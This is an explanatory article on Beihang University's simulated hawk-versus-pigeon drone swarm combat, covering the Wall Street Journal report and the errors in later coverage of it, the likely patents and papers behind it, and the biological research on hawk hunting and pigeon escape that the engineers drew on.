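# Beihang University's hawk-and-pigeon simulation of drone swarm combat

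## What did the Wall Street Journal report about Beihang's drone simulation?

Engineers at Beihang University in Beijing have written a computer model of combat between two groups of drones, one defending and one attacking. The defenders follow rules based on how hawks hunt, and the attackers follow rules based on how pigeons behave. The model is part of research on swarms, which are groups of drones that coordinate with one another so that no person has to steer each aircraft. In January 2026, the Wall Street Journal described a test in which five "hawks" destroyed five "pigeons" in 5.3 seconds.

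### Josh Chin's article

The Journal published Josh Chin's article, *China Trains AI-Controlled Weapons With Learning From Hawks, Coyotes*, on 24 January 2026, according to a 2026 notice from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre whose analyst Sam Bresnick contributed comments to the piece. The print version followed on 26 January, the date the Hoover Institution gives. The article covered the Chinese military's use of AI, from drone swarms to armed robot dogs, and the hawks and pigeons were one example among many. According to BGR's *China Is Using Predators To Train Their New AI Weapons*, Chin drew on patent filings, government tenders and university research papers, and none of the retellings mentions him or anyone else watching drones fight.

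According to the version of the report in Inbox.lv's *China Trains AI to Control Weapons Using the Experience of Hawks*, Chinese engineers looked to animals for ways to model clashes between drone swarms. They observed how hawks select their prey, and trained defending drones to pick out and destroy the most vulnerable enemy aircraft. They modelled the attacking drones on pigeons and trained them to evade the defenders. In a five-against-five simulation, the hawk drones destroyed all the pigeon drones in 5.3 seconds. The engineers received a patent for the research in April 2024, one of hundreds granted to Chinese defence companies and universities with military ties for swarm work. Chin named Professor Duan Haibin as the leader of the modelling.

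Inbox.lv does not name the university. BGR does, and credits the Journal for it.

Neither outlet gives the drones' speed, their starting distance, the range at which a hawk could destroy a pigeon, or the number of times the engineers ran the fight. Without those figures, 5.3 seconds is hard to interpret. Neither gives a patent number either, which makes the document behind the story harder to find.

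Chin included a caution from Justin Bradley, an aerospace engineer at North Carolina State University who works on autonomous systems. Bradley said the difficulty lies in getting algorithms like these to work on real drones in realistic combat. Most of the later coverage left him out.

### Beihang and Duan's group

Beihang, formerly the Beijing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics, specialises in aerospace engineering. BGR counts it among seven Chinese universities with strong links to the military. Curry (2026), in *China's Military Labs Build 'Apex Predator' Drones, Robot Packs*, calls them the Seven Sons of National Defense. Duan is a full professor in Beihang's School of Automation Science and Electrical Engineering and, according to Beihang University's *Prof. Haibin Duan's Homepage*, heads the Bio-Inspired Autonomous Flight Systems research group. "Bio-inspired" means that the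 engineers describe an animal's behaviour or one of its organs in equations or a procedure, then use the result to control a machine.

This group has drawn on birds for years. Beihang University's list of Duan's publications includes books on swarm control (2018), artificial vision modelled on the eagle's eye (2021) and pigeon-inspired optimisation (2023), a search algorithm loosely based on how pigeons find their way home. In *Homing Pigeon-Inspired Autonomous Navigation System for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles*, Duan, Xin and Shi (2021) turned a model of pigeon homing into a system that guides a drone back to its starting point. The 2026 papers listed in Beihang University's *Haibin Duan* include one on landing a drone on an unmanned boat with "raptor vision". Inbox.lv reports that Duan told a drone conference in Beijing in July that Chinese researchers were trying to copy the eyes of eagles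 and fruit flies, which is in line with this work.

Duan acknowledges both military and civilian uses of drone swarms. *无人飞行器集群自主控制专题序言*, Duan's preface to a journal's special issue on swarm control, lists military reconnaissance first among those uses, followed by disaster relief, deliveries and crop protection.

### Swarms, and who is attacking whom

In a drone swarm, each drone senses its neighbours, or receives radio signals from them, and adjusts its flight to what they are doing. These adjustments together produce the group's behaviour. Several hundred drones can fly together without being a swarm. In a typical light show, for example, software plans every drone's path beforehand. CETC, a state-owned Chinese electronics company, also makes interaction between drones central to its definition of a swarm. The company warned that seeing hundreds of drones fly together impresses people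 but doesn't prove that the drones could fight, according to *Drone swarm tech valued by both defense and civilian sectors* (Liang, 2026).

Flocks of birds already do much of what engineers want from drone swarms. *无人机仿鸟群协同控制发展现状及关键技术* (He, Chen and colleagues, 2024), a review that Duan co-wrote, gives two reasons for copying flocks: the birds are highly autonomous, and the flock is robust. For drones, robustness would mean that the group carries on after losing some of its members. *China Perfecting AI-Driven Robots & Drones For Warfare* (Brane Space, 2026), a blog post about the print article, notes that present swarms depend almost entirely on radio links between the drones, which electronic attack easily disrupts.

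In the Beihang model, one swarm of drones tries to reach a target, such as a base, and another swarm tries to stop it on the way. Researchers call this kind of problem a target-attacker-defender game. *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense* (2023), a paper from Beihang and Peng Cheng Laboratory, applies it to whole swarms under the name "hawk-pigeon game".

The target matters because it changes what counts as winning. Suppose an attacker starts 1,000 metres from a base and flies straight at it at 20 metres per second, arriving after 50 seconds. A defender that needs 60 seconds to catch it loses, even if it is the faster aircraft, while a slow defender that starts between the attacker and the base may win. Inbox.lv's account mentions defending and attacking drones but no base, so the news coverage doesn't make clear whether the pigeons in the five-on-five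 test were heading for a target.

In the Journal's account the hawks defend, although readers might expect a predator to attack. The Beihang group has also used the opposite roles. *Harris' Hawk and Pigeon Inspired Attack-Defense Decision Making* (He, Huo and colleagues, 2022) bases its attacking behaviour on how Harris's hawks hunt and its defending behaviour on how pigeons respond to threats. Its model uses a "situation function", a formula that scores the state of the fight, to decide which drones attack and which defend. Because the roles vary, anyone matching the newspaper story to a Beihang paper has to check which bird is on which side.

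### What it means to simulate a fight

A program that simulates a drone fight stores a few numbers for each aircraft, such as its position, speed and heading. It uses a set of rules to work out what each drone will do next, moves them all forward by a fraction of a second, and repeats. A drone "dies" when it meets a condition in the program, such as an opponent getting within a set distance of it. The programmers choose that condition and everything else in the simulation.

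Engineers control far fewer conditions in a flight test than in a simulation. Wind can push the aircraft around, radio messages can arrive late, and a camera can lose sight of a small drone against a cloud. A simulation includes these problems only if its developers add them.

Simulations vary a good deal in how much detail their programmers include. The 2023 hawk-pigeon paper uses an aircraft model with six degrees of freedom, so each drone can move along three axes and rotate about three. This is more demanding than treating each drone as a moving point, but it is still a model. By contrast, ForkLog's *AI pilot beats human in aerial dogfight in 90 seconds* describes a Chinese flight test in which two small drones dueled in real-world conditions, one controlled by an onboard computer and the other by an experienced remote pilot.

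In this field, a run of a program counts as an experiment, so the words "experiment" and "test" are not evidence that anything flew. The 2023 paper's abstract mentions "comparative experiments in different scenarios", and Duan, Xin and Shi report "experimental results" from what they explicitly call a simulation platform.

Simulated victories can also be very one-sided. In May 2026, a team at Northwestern Polytechnical University, another Chinese institution, reported a 100% kill rate for its simulated swarm. The drone news site DroneXL (2026) advised "heavy skepticism". A perfect score may come from good tactics or from an opponent that the programmers made too easy to beat.

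### What later coverage got wrong

The Journal's story travelled quickly, and some outlets worked from other outlets' summaries. Three mistakes recur.

The ten combatants were simulated drones, though some accounts could give the impression that live birds took part. 112.ua's *How China's Drones Are Learning from Hawks to Transform Modern Warfare* describes hawks eliminating pigeons in a "five-on-five" experiment and mentions "natural avian instincts". Brane Space writes of researchers "using actual hawks" to see how the birds choose prey, but in the next sentence calls the combatants "AI driven hawks" and "AI doves". Inbox.lv does say that the engineers observed how hawks select their prey, but not whether they watched the birds themselves or read what biologists had written.

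The combat appears to have been simulated, although some coverage reads as if physical drones fought. In February DroneXL (2026) reported that hawk-trained drones had beaten their opponents "in controlled testing". DroneXL got the story from BGR, which got it from the Journal, and BGR's article calls the event a test without saying that it was a simulation. Accounts closer to the original describe a simulation. The Trumpet's one-paragraph *China trains drones to fight like animals* calls it a "five-on-five" simulation, Brane Space describes simulated clashes between swarms, and Inbox.lv credits Duan with leading the "modeling". Bradley's remark also suggests a simulation, because it would be odd to say that about swarms that had already fought in the air.

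The most serious mistake is the claim that China has put the system into service. OECD's *China Develops AI-Driven Autonomous Weapons Inspired by Animal Behavior* (2026), an entry in a database of AI incidents, states that swarms mimicking hawks and doves "are being actively tested and deployed". It therefore classes the news as an incident, a category for harm, rather than as a hazard, the milder label. The entry discloses that an AI system generated the text, and the OECD adds that it does not represent its official views. By contrast, Brane Space quotes Chin as saying that actual use of military AI is "still in its infancy and shrouded in secrecy".

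Articles by BGR and Curry could lead readers to confuse research from Duan's group with separate military drone systems. BGR mentions the April 2024 patent in the same sentence as army demonstrations in which a single soldier controlled 200 drones. Curry goes directly from university research on animal behaviour to hardware, "the drone systems, known as Swarm I and Swarm II". According to Liang, Swarm-2 is a ground combat vehicle in a launch system called Atlas, which Chinese state television demonstrated in March 2026. Neither article offers evidence that Atlas, or the drones in the 200-aircraft demonstration, use anything from Duan's group. Curry also attributes the evasive behaviour to coyotes, while the Journal's account of this project attributes it to pigeons.

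SavvyMonk's newsletter *China Is Training Drones to Hunt Like Predators* says that the hawk and dove drones learned their skills from each other in continuous simulation, and bases most of its alarm on that claim. Inbox.lv's much fuller account does not include this claim, though it does use the word "trained", which may or may not mean machine learning.

### Pigeons, doves and a different game

The Journal probably wrote "doves", since BGR, Brane Space and The Trumpet all use that word, while Inbox.lv and 112.ua, whose English is a translation, have "pigeons". "Doves" is not an error, because the Chinese word *ge* covers both birds. Similarly, *ying* covers both hawks and eagles, and the English title of another Beihang paper, *仿鹰鸽捕食逃逸行为的多无人机分组对抗博弈方法*, has "eagles and pigeons". But "pigeon" is better in English, because "hawks and doves" already names a well-known model in evolutionary biology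 that has nothing to do with predators.

John Maynard Smith and George Price began that line of work in 1973 to explain why animals of the same species so often settle disputes by display, without serious injury. In the hawk-dove game, as Maynard Smith later set it out, two animals of one species compete for something that gives the winner V extra offspring. An animal playing "hawk" escalates until it wins or gets hurt. An animal playing "dove" displays, and retreats if the other escalates. An injury reduces an animal's offspring by C. Two hawks each have an even chance of winning or being hurt, so each averages (V − C)/2. When a hawk meets a dove, the hawk gets V and the dove gets nothing. Two doves average V/2 each.

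With V = 4 and C = 10, the payoff matrix, a table giving the result for each combination of choices, looks like this:

| | Against a hawk | Against a dove |
|---|---|---|
| **A hawk gets** | −3 | 4 |
| **A dove gets** | 0 | 2 |

Neither behaviour can take over. A single hawk does very well in a population of doves, while a dove among hawks scores 0, which is better than the −3 hawks score against each other. The population settles where both score the same on average, which is when the share of hawks equals V/C, here 40%. There, a hawk averages 0.4 × (−3) + 0.6 × 4 = 1.2, and a dove averages 0.6 × 2 = 1.2. If hawks become more common than that, doves do better and their numbers recover.

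In the biologists' game, hawks and doves can belong to the same family, and neither eats the other. In Beihang's game, they are opposing teams, and hawks are allies. The biologists calculate what mix of behaviours evolution can sustain, and their animals have no position or speed. The 2023 Beihang paper determines which side wins from a given starting position, based on the time a defender needs to intercept an attacker.

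## Which patent and papers lie behind the report?

The patent behind the Journal's story remains unidentified. Press coverage dates it to April 2024 but gives no number, title or inventors. Three Beihang patent applications on swarm combat are fairly close in subject, but they became public between 2019 and 2021, and none is a convincing match. Among the papers, *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense*, from December 2023, best fits the Journal's description, although none of the coverage mentions it.

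China's patent office keeps a public register, searchable by owner, inventor and date. Searching it for patents with Duan's name and an April 2024 date would probably settle the question. Without the patent number, we can only guess which paper matches the patent, though some papers are much more likely than others.

### How a Chinese patent moves from application to grant

In China, a method of controlling drones can only get an invention patent. The patent office also grants utility model patents without a full examination, but these cover only the shape or structure of a product.

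The applicant first files a description of the invention with the China National Intellectual Property Administration, the country's patent office. The filing also includes claims, the numbered sentences that define what the applicant wants to own. The filing date matters because the examiner will compare the claims with what the public knew before that day.

The patent office checks the paperwork and publishes the application 18 months after filing, or sooner if the applicant asks. The published application has a number ending in A. The office may not yet have judged whether the invention is new.

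The office normally starts a full examination only when the applicant requests it. If the applicant doesn't do so within three years of the filing date, the office treats the application as withdrawn. An examiner searches earlier patents and papers and sends the applicant objections, and the applicant often narrows the claims in reply. If the examiner is satisfied, the office grants the patent and publishes it again under the same number, now with a B at the end. Protection can last until 20 years after the filing date.

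Suppose a team filed a patent application in March 2022. The office would publish it by about September 2023 and might grant the patent in April 2024. A journalist could write that the team "patented" its method in any of those three months and have a document to cite.

### Was April 2024 the filing or the grant?

The patent was probably granted in April 2024. In Inbox.lv's version of the Journal article, the research "earned the engineers a patent" that month, one of hundreds "issued" in recent years. A patent office issues a patent when it grants one. The same passage also counts at least 930 Chinese patent applications on swarm intelligence published since the start of 2022, against about 60 in the United States, so Chin seems to have distinguished applications from patents.

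Later outlets reported this less clearly. 112.ua says the patent was "granted in April 2024", which agrees with Inbox.lv but adds little evidence, since 112.ua took the story from another Ukrainian outlet, TSN.ua. BGR says "first patented in April 2024", which could mean a filing or a grant.

The dates alone don't rule out a filing in April 2024, because the patent office would have published that application by October 2025, three months before Chin's article appeared. Inbox.lv's text is also a translation, so its choice of verbs is limited evidence.

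There is a stronger argument that the patent wasn't filed in April 2024, but it holds only if the patent covers the same method as the December 2023 paper. Chinese law counts an inventor's own publications against a later application, with narrow exceptions, and the paper would already have made the method public. In that case, April 2024 was almost certainly the date of a later stage in the patent process.

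The April 2024 grant also means the work is older than the news coverage suggests. The engineers must have filed before then, quite possibly in 2022 or 2023, and they would normally have run their simulations before filing. The five-on-five test was probably at least two years old when the Journal described it.

### The patent applications

Duan's group was seeking patents on swarm combat by 2019. *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster air combat method based on wolf roundup behavior*, an application by Huo, Yu and colleagues published on 30 July 2019, models drones on wolves surrounding prey. In its worked example, seven drones encircle three enemy targets, aiming for a ring with a radius of 50 metres. This isn't the patent in the Journal's story, because the animal and the numbers are different.

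Its twelve inventors include Duan; Ruan Wanying, later the first author of the December 2023 hawk-pigeon paper; and Tong Bingda, first author of a 2024 paper on eagles and pigeons. Several others reappear on later patents and papers. The hawk-and-pigeon work therefore came from people who had already spent years deriving rules for drones from how animals hunt, and the missing patent may well list some of the same inventors.

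A stronger candidate is Beihang University's *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster cooperative confrontation control method*, which China's patent office published on 26 January 2021 as CN112269396A. Duan and six co-inventors describe a method "simulating eagle pigeon intelligent game", in the translated title's words. In their example, blue drones try to find and strike the red team's only base, and red drones intercept them. The attacking and defending roles match those in the Journal's account, as do the birds, but the example has 50 drones on each side, ten times as many as the Journal reported.

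The hawk and the pigeon in this application's title may stand for two choices open to a drone rather than for predator and prey. Chinese writers use the same words, *yingge boyi*, for the hawk-dove game in biology. Duan's team calculates a payoff matrix and then a mixed strategy, a rule that picks among choices with set probabilities, and a biologist could solve the hawk-dove game in the same way. In the abstract, the teams are called only red and blue.

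The office published another application, CN112783209A, on 11 May 2021. Beihang University's *Unmanned aerial vehicle cluster confrontation control method* (2021) deals with assigning targets, or deciding which drone should attack which opponent. This is closer to the Journal's detail about hawks picking out the most vulnerable aircraft. However, the abstract doesn't mention hawks, and the pigeons are part of the search algorithm that finds a good assignment rather than a representation of the enemy.

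The database Patsnap lists both applications as "active", which usually means that the office has granted a patent and that it is still in force. Either could have been granted in April 2024. For the January 2021 application, that would have been more than three years after publication, which is possible, but Chinese examiners have taken less than two years on average in recent years.

A separate patent filed after all three applications is more likely to be behind the report than any of them. Of the three, the January 2021 application fits best, followed by the one from May 2021, and the wolf application fits much less well. The later patent may be hard to identify by its title, which might not mention hawks or pigeons. Beihang might also share ownership of it, because Duan lists a second affiliation, Peng Cheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, on two papers from 2024.

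One lead is a 2026 patent application, CN122008186A, which lists Duan among its inventors. It covers a drone that grabs objects with a mechanical arm, whose swing imitates a hunting hawk. One of its claims refers, out of place, to a combat method for groups of drones based on the "eagle pigeon game". Someone may have reused the wording of an older patent document and left that line in by mistake. The older document could be the missing patent, or just the application from January 2021.

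### The papers

The December 2023 paper, by Ruan, Sun, Deng and Duan, has the right roles, and its defending drones have their own attack tactics and pursuit strategies. It appeared four months before the patent's reported date, about the gap one would expect if a team filed for a patent, sent a paper to a journal and waited for both. The abstract doesn't include the 5.3-second figure, but abstracts seldom give the length of a single run, so its absence is only weak evidence against a match.

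*Multi-UAV grouping confrontation game method* (Tong, Duan and Wei, 2024) matches the report almost as well as the 2023 paper. Its full title includes the phrase "pursuit evasion behavior of eagles and pigeons", and the Chinese version uses words for preying and escaping. This is very close to the Journal's description of hawks that choose their prey and pigeons that dodge. Neither the title nor the newspaper accounts mention a base for the pigeons to attack. However, the 2023 paper is about target defence, which better fits Inbox.lv's description of the hawk drones as "defensive".

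The May 2024 date doesn't count against Tong and colleagues' paper. Its identifier contains the year 2023, so the journal had probably accepted it months before the issue came out. The same goes for Lei and Duan's *Decision-making of multi-UAV combat game via enhanced competitive learning pigeon-inspired optimization*, which is dated January 2024 but has an identifier containing the year 2022. Lei and Duan score the state of a fight, build a payoff matrix from the scores and search for a mixed strategy. That continues the line of the 2021 applications, but their pigeons, too, are part of the search algorithm, so the paper is a weak match for a story about hawks hunting pigeons.

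The 2022 conference paper by He and colleagues is weaker still, because the birds' roles are reversed.

| Date | Document | Type | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2019 | Huo and colleagues, CN110069076A | Patent application | Drones surround targets as wolves do, seven against three |
| January 2021 | Beihang University, CN112269396A | Patent application | An "eagle pigeon" game with 50 drones a side and one base |
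| May 2021 | Beihang University, CN112783209A | Patent application | A pigeon-based algorithm decides which drone attacks which opponent |
| 2022 | He and colleagues | Conference paper | Attack modelled on Harris's hawks, defence on pigeons |
| December 2023 | *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics* | Journal paper | A swarm defends a target; the closest match in subject |
| January 2024 | Lei and Duan | Journal paper | Combat decisions by payoff matrix and pigeon-inspired search |
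| April 2024 | Unidentified | Probably a patent grant | Five hawks destroy five pigeons in 5.3 seconds, according to the Journal |
| May 2024 | Tong and colleagues | Journal paper | Groups of drones fight in three dimensions, modelled on eagles and pigeons |

The best evidence for a match would be the 5.3 seconds. Many simulations might put five drones on each side, and several of these documents have one team defending against another, but such a specific time is nearly unique. A paper without it could still describe the work that the Journal wrote about, because a team can run one simulation for a patent and a different one for a paper on the same method.

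### What a grant proves

Chinese patent examiners check whether an invention is new, involves an inventive step and has a practical use. Suppose a team claims a method that scores every attacker by how easy it would be to hit, then sends the nearest defender after the easiest one. If an earlier paper contains both steps, the claim isn't new. If the steps appear in separate earlier papers, the claim lacks an inventive step when combining them would have been obvious to an ordinary engineer.

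The practical-use requirement is that someone can make or use the invention and that it produces some useful effect. This rules out perpetual-motion machines, but a drone-control method that runs on a computer meets it easily. The applicant must also describe the method clearly enough for another engineer to carry it out.

Patent examiners work from documents. They don't test drones, and they don't normally rerun the applicant's simulation. In the January 2021 application, the inventors present their 50-a-side example as verification that the method is effective. They ran it in MATLAB, a program for numerical computing, on a machine with an Intel i7 processor and 8 gigabytes of memory, roughly what an ordinary laptop had at the time. An examiner can accept such an example without judging whether the simulated enemy was a capable opponent.

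A patent grant would be decent evidence that the hawk-and-pigeon method differed from what other engineers had published, and it would let the owner stop others from using the method commercially in China. The finding of novelty wouldn't be final, since anyone can ask the patent office to declare a granted patent invalid. The grant also wouldn't be evidence that the method wins fights, because a tactic can be new simply because nobody else thought it worth trying.

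Chinese law lets the state handle inventions that touch on national security separately and keep them out of the public register. If Chin found this patent among ordinary filings, the authorities had not treated the invention that way.

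## What do hawks and pigeons do, and what did the engineers borrow?

In the abstract of *Hawk-Pigeon Game Tactics for Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Swarm Target Defense*, Duan's team say they based their defenders' tactics on how hawks hunt and their attackers' movement on how pigeons fly home in groups. In the Journal's slightly different account, the hawks pick out the most vulnerable prey and the pigeons evade them. Biologists have tested all of these ideas on real birds, using GPS loggers, stereo cameras and a radio-controlled falcon, and some hold up much better than others.

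### Do hawks pick the most vulnerable prey?

A hawk chasing one pigeon in a flock of 30 has to keep track of it while 29 similar birds cross its view. When this makes the hawk less successful, biologists call it the confusion effect. A flock can also protect its members through dilution, even when the hawk isn't confused. If the hawk catches one bird out of 30, each bird has a one in 30 chance of being caught.

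A hawk might overcome the confusion by attacking a bird that looks different. Christian Rutz, a zoologist at Oxford, studied goshawks hunting feral pigeons in Hamburg, where most pigeons are grey-blue and many flocks include a few white ones. In *Predator Fitness Increases with Selectivity for Odd Prey* (2012), he reported that goshawks selectively killed pigeons of rare colours. The most selective hawks also bred best, even after he allowed for their age. In *Hawks win, doves pay for being odd*, Rutz told Wilton that young males apparently have to learn the skill over several years.

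Older fieldwork in Poland by a researcher named Pielowski, which Mueller summarised in the journal *The Auk*, suggests that goshawks prefer pigeons of a rare colour rather than any one colour. Dark birds made up 13% of the pigeons in village lofts but 60% of those that goshawks killed in a nearby forest. When Pielowski stocked a loft with 86% dark birds and 14% with a lot of white in their plumage, the goshawks aimed 35% of their attacks at the white minority. The evidence beyond goshawks is thinner. *Tests of the Oddity Effect Hypothesis in mixed-species parid flocks*, a 2026 study of chickadees, titmice and nuthatches, describes support for the general idea as "comparatively limited".

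A white pigeon may be easier to follow even if it flies as well as its neighbours, though. In *The Young, the Weak and the Sick*, Genovart, Negre and colleagues (2010) tested whether raptors take birds in poor condition. They used a cull of yellow-legged gulls to compare birds killed by trained raptors with birds people had shot at random, which gave a fair sample of those available. Post-mortems showed that the raptors had taken more juveniles, more sick gulls and more gulls with poor muscles than chance would predict. They had also taken more gulls with unusually good muscles, which doesn't fit the idea that raptors choose the weak.

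Behaviour also affects a pigeon's chance of survival. In *Personality and morphological traits affect pigeon survival from raptor attacks*, researchers tested how homing pigeons behaved, and raptors later attacked some of the birds on their way home. Pigeons that fled early from an approaching person, or got out of a confined space quickly, were more likely to survive. Those that struggled more when held were more likely to die, which may be because a captured bird that goes limp sometimes gets a chance to escape.

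These studies mostly compare birds that raptors killed with birds that they didn't. Even if a hunter catches some kinds of animal far more often than others, that doesn't prove it chose them, since they may just be in its way more often. Two studies of Swainson's hawks at a cave in New Mexico come closer to showing whether the hawks choose their prey. Between 700,000 and 900,000 bats roost there and stream out in a dense column before dusk.

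Brighton, Zusi and colleagues (2021), in *Aerial attack strategies of hawks hunting bats*, recorded 239 attacks. They counted a bat as alone if it was more than five body lengths from the column or flying in a different direction. For the 228 attacks in which they could classify the target, the figures work out as follows:

| | Lone bats | Bats in the column |
|---|---|---|
| **Share of all bats** | about 0.2% | about 99.8% |
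| **Attacks** | 23 | 205 |
| **Catches** | 3 | 63 |
| **Catches per attack** | 13% | 31% |

The researchers split a lone bat's extra risk into the risk of being attacked and the risk of being caught once attacked. There were about 500 bats in the column for every lone one, so a lone bat was 23/205 × 500, or about 56, times as likely to be attacked as a bat in the column. Once attacked, it was 13/31, or about 0.4, times as likely to be caught. Multiplying the two makes a lone bat roughly 24 times as likely to be caught overall. Hawks caught only three lone bats, so the true figure could easily be 8 or 70. The difference in catches per attack could be chance, but there is no sign that the column confused the hawks.

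In *Raptors avoid the confusion effect by targeting fixed points*, Brighton, Kloepper and colleagues (2022) tested whether the hawks were aiming at particular bats. They reconstructed 62 attacks in three dimensions and simulated each hawk's path under different assumptions. When the simulated hawk steered after the bat that the real hawk tried to grab, its path was typically off by 2.1% of its length. When it held a turn of constant radius into the swarm, the error was 0.3%. This comparison somewhat favours the constant turn, because the researchers gave that simulation the hawk's real end point. But steering at the bat's final position also fitted better than steering at the moving bat. For falcons chasing single targets, steering at the moving target fitted better.

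The hawks apparently dived at a place in the swarm and grabbed whichever bat they were about to hit. When two moving objects are on course to collide, each stays in the same direction from the other as the distance shrinks. To the hawk, a bat on a collision course therefore stands out because it looks still against the distant background while its neighbours drift past. Lone bats probably died more often because a hawk turning towards the column met them first.

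So the Journal's phrase is reasonable if it means that birds of prey are more likely to kill prey that is odd, young, sick or isolated. There is much weaker evidence that a hawk looks over a flock and selects the easiest victim. The strongest evidence for that concerns goshawks and odd-coloured pigeons.

Five drones are also a much sparser group than a column of bats. *Coevolutionary attack and avoidance strategies in predators and grouping prey*, a recent review, suggests that diving at a fixed point would work less well against sparse groups, where a collision is less likely. A defender facing five attackers still needs a way to choose a target, and the engineers have to define "vulnerable" for aircraft, since age and sickness don't apply. They could use an aircraft's distance, its speed or its separation from the others. The evidence from bats offers some support for using separation,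 but none of these studies gives a formula for weighing it against distance and speed.

### How a hawk steers

For their 2019 paper *Hawks steer attacks using a guidance system tuned for close pursuit*, Brighton and Taylor filmed 50 flights in which five captive-bred Harris's hawks chased a lure that pulleys dragged along the ground in random zigzags. They then looked for a guidance law, a rule that sets how sharply the hawk turns based on what it sees.

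Two simple laws were candidates for how the hawk steers. Under proportional pursuit, the hawk turns faster the further its heading is from the direction of the target, so it ends up chasing from behind. Under proportional navigation, it turns in proportion to how quickly the direction to the target is changing. If it responds strongly enough, that direction stops changing and the hawk is on course to intercept the target. Falcons and homing missiles steer this way.

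The Harris's hawks fitted a mixture of the two:

turn rate = N × (rate at which the direction to the target changes) + K × (angle from the hawk's heading to the target)

The best values were N = 0.7 and K = 1.2 per second, with a delay of 0.09 seconds between seeing and turning. If the lure is 20 degrees to the left of the hawk's heading, and the direction from hawk to lure is swinging left at 10 degrees per second, the hawk turns left at 0.7 × 10 + 1.2 × 20 = 31 degrees per second.

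Using these three numbers for all 50 flights, Brighton and Taylor reproduced the hawks' paths with a typical error of 0.34 metres. The error for each of the simpler laws was about half a metre, even when they refitted its numbers to every flight. A hawk using the mixture doesn't overreact when its prey zigzags, which suits a bird that chases hares through bushes. In open air, it is usually quicker to head the target off.

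An engineer could put this equation into a drone almost unchanged. But "the hawk's hunting mechanism" in the Beihang abstract could mean many things, because goshawks, Harris's hawks and Swainson's hawks hunt differently. The Harris's hawks were also following something that moved like a hare rather than a pigeon.

It is also debatable who borrowed from whom, because biologists took these guidance laws from missile engineering and checked which ones fitted animals. According to *Visual versus visual-inertial guidance in hawks pursuing terrestrial targets*, a 2023 study, proportional navigation closely matches the steering of falcons, bats and two kinds of predatory fly, while proportional pursuit matches blowflies, tiger beetles and honeybees. A drone designer who copies proportional navigation from a falcon is therefore copying a method that missile designers have had for decades.

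### How pigeons fly home together

Homing pigeons return to their loft from many kilometres away, often in flocks. In *Hierarchical group dynamics in pigeon flocks* (2010), Nagy, Ákos and colleagues asked which birds decide the route. They fitted 13 pigeons with GPS loggers that recorded five positions a second, and tracked 15 flights by flocks of up to ten. Eleven flights were around the loft, and four were journeys home from about 14 kilometres away.

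For each pair of birds, the researchers shifted one bird's flight record in time until the two birds' directions matched best. If pigeon B's direction at any moment was closest to pigeon A's direction 0.4 seconds earlier, A was leading and B was copying. In 63% of pairs one bird clearly led, and the average delay was 0.37 seconds. Most flocks had an orderly ranking, with circular chains of copying (A leads B, B leads C, C leads A) in only three of the 15 flights. Leaders tended to fly near the front. They may also have been better navigators on their own, but there were too few pigeons to tell.

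Ranking matters for drones because it lets a flock agree on a direction without a single commander, and each follower only has to watch a few others. The pigeon study is good evidence about group homing, but nothing was attacking the birds, so it doesn't show how they would behave if a hawk were chasing them.

### What pigeons do when a falcon attacks

Researchers can't control when wild falcons attack, so they built the RobotFalcon, which looks like a male peregrine and has propellers on its wings. A pilot on the ground steers it using a camera on its head. In *Absence of "selfish herd" dynamics in bird flocks under threat*, Sankey, Storms and colleagues (2021) used it to chase homing pigeons on 27 flights and left the pigeons alone on another 16. They tested small flocks of 8 to 10 birds and large ones of 27 to 34.

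"Selfish herd" refers to an old idea that threatened animals crowd towards the middle of the group so that others are left on the outside. Chased pigeons were no more drawn to the centre of the flock than unchased ones, whatever the flock's size. They turned away from the direction in which the falcon was flying, and some left the flock when it came very close. When escaping and staying in line with neighbours required opposite turns, the pigeons chose escape more often the nearer the falcon was.

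The pigeons also kept turning towards home, though this tendency was fairly weak. On a standard scale of effect size, it scored 0.13, compared with 0.29 for lining up with neighbours and 0.44 for turning away from the falcon. Real pigeons therefore home and evade at the same time, which helps to reconcile the 2023 abstract's description of the Beihang pigeons as homing with the newspaper's description of them as evading.

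Pigeons flying alone are even more persistent. In *Old habits die hard*, Cerritelli, Marinoni and colleagues placed the RobotFalcon on the regular routes of 23 trained pigeons. The pigeons began descending about 200 metres from the robot and roughly halved their altitude, but they kept to their usual routes, even on later flights. But the robot never properly engaged six of them, and most of the others met it only once, so the pigeons may have had too few bad experiences to make a detour worthwhile.

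In *Self-organization of collective escape in pigeon flocks*, Papadopoulou, Hildenbrandt and colleagues (2022) used Sankey and colleagues' GPS data to build a computer model of how a flock escapes together. Each simulated pigeon responds to its seven nearest neighbours within view. It aligns its heading with theirs, moves towards them, avoids the nearest one if it gets within a metre, and turns away from the predator's heading. The model adds these responses together using fixed weights. Alignment has the largest weight, 10, while avoiding the predator has a weight of only 2.

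The simulated pigeons turned away from the predator more often when it was close, as the real pigeons had, even though the model didn't tell them its distance or increase their urge to escape as it approached. As the predator closed in, flock members increasingly turned the same way, so coordinating with the flock no longer conflicted with escaping.

The same group has since studied starlings, which form larger flocks and escape in more complicated ways. Papadopoulou, Hildenbrandt and colleagues (2026), in *A mechanistic understanding of collective escape in starling flocks*, filmed flocks fleeing the RobotFalcon and found that one part of a flock could turn while another dived or split off. In their model, a level turn and a dive were enough to produce several of these patterns, provided that birds copied their neighbours. They also warn that different rules can produce the same pattern,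 so a realistic-looking simulation doesn't prove that the birds follow its rules.

Very little of this behavior is unique to pigeons. *A robotic falcon induces similar collective escape responses in different bird species* reports that flocks of other birds, including gulls and lapwings, react to the robot in much the same way. The Beihang engineers could probably have named their attackers after any of these species.

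### Which parts carry over to drones?

Group homing is the Beihang team's best-supported borrowing. Pigeons fly to a shared destination, coordinate with neighbours and follow leaders, and drones attacking a base need to do something similar. It is unclear from the abstract whether the team used Nagy and colleagues' ranking or any other measured result. Duan knows this research, though. The 2024 review of bird-inspired swarms that he wrote with He and colleagues cites the 2010 study and *Emergence of splits and collective turns in pigeon flocks under predation*, which analysed 43 flocks from the RobotFalcon experiment.

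Evasion is also well supported by evidence, but the 2023 abstract doesn't mention it. Perhaps the full model includes it, or the Journal was describing other work from the group, such as Tong and colleagues' 2024 paper. A published rule would count as pigeon-like if the attackers turned away from a defender's heading and stayed in line with their neighbours. A rule that made attackers dodge at random, or always flee directly away from the nearest defender, would have little basis in pigeon behaviour.

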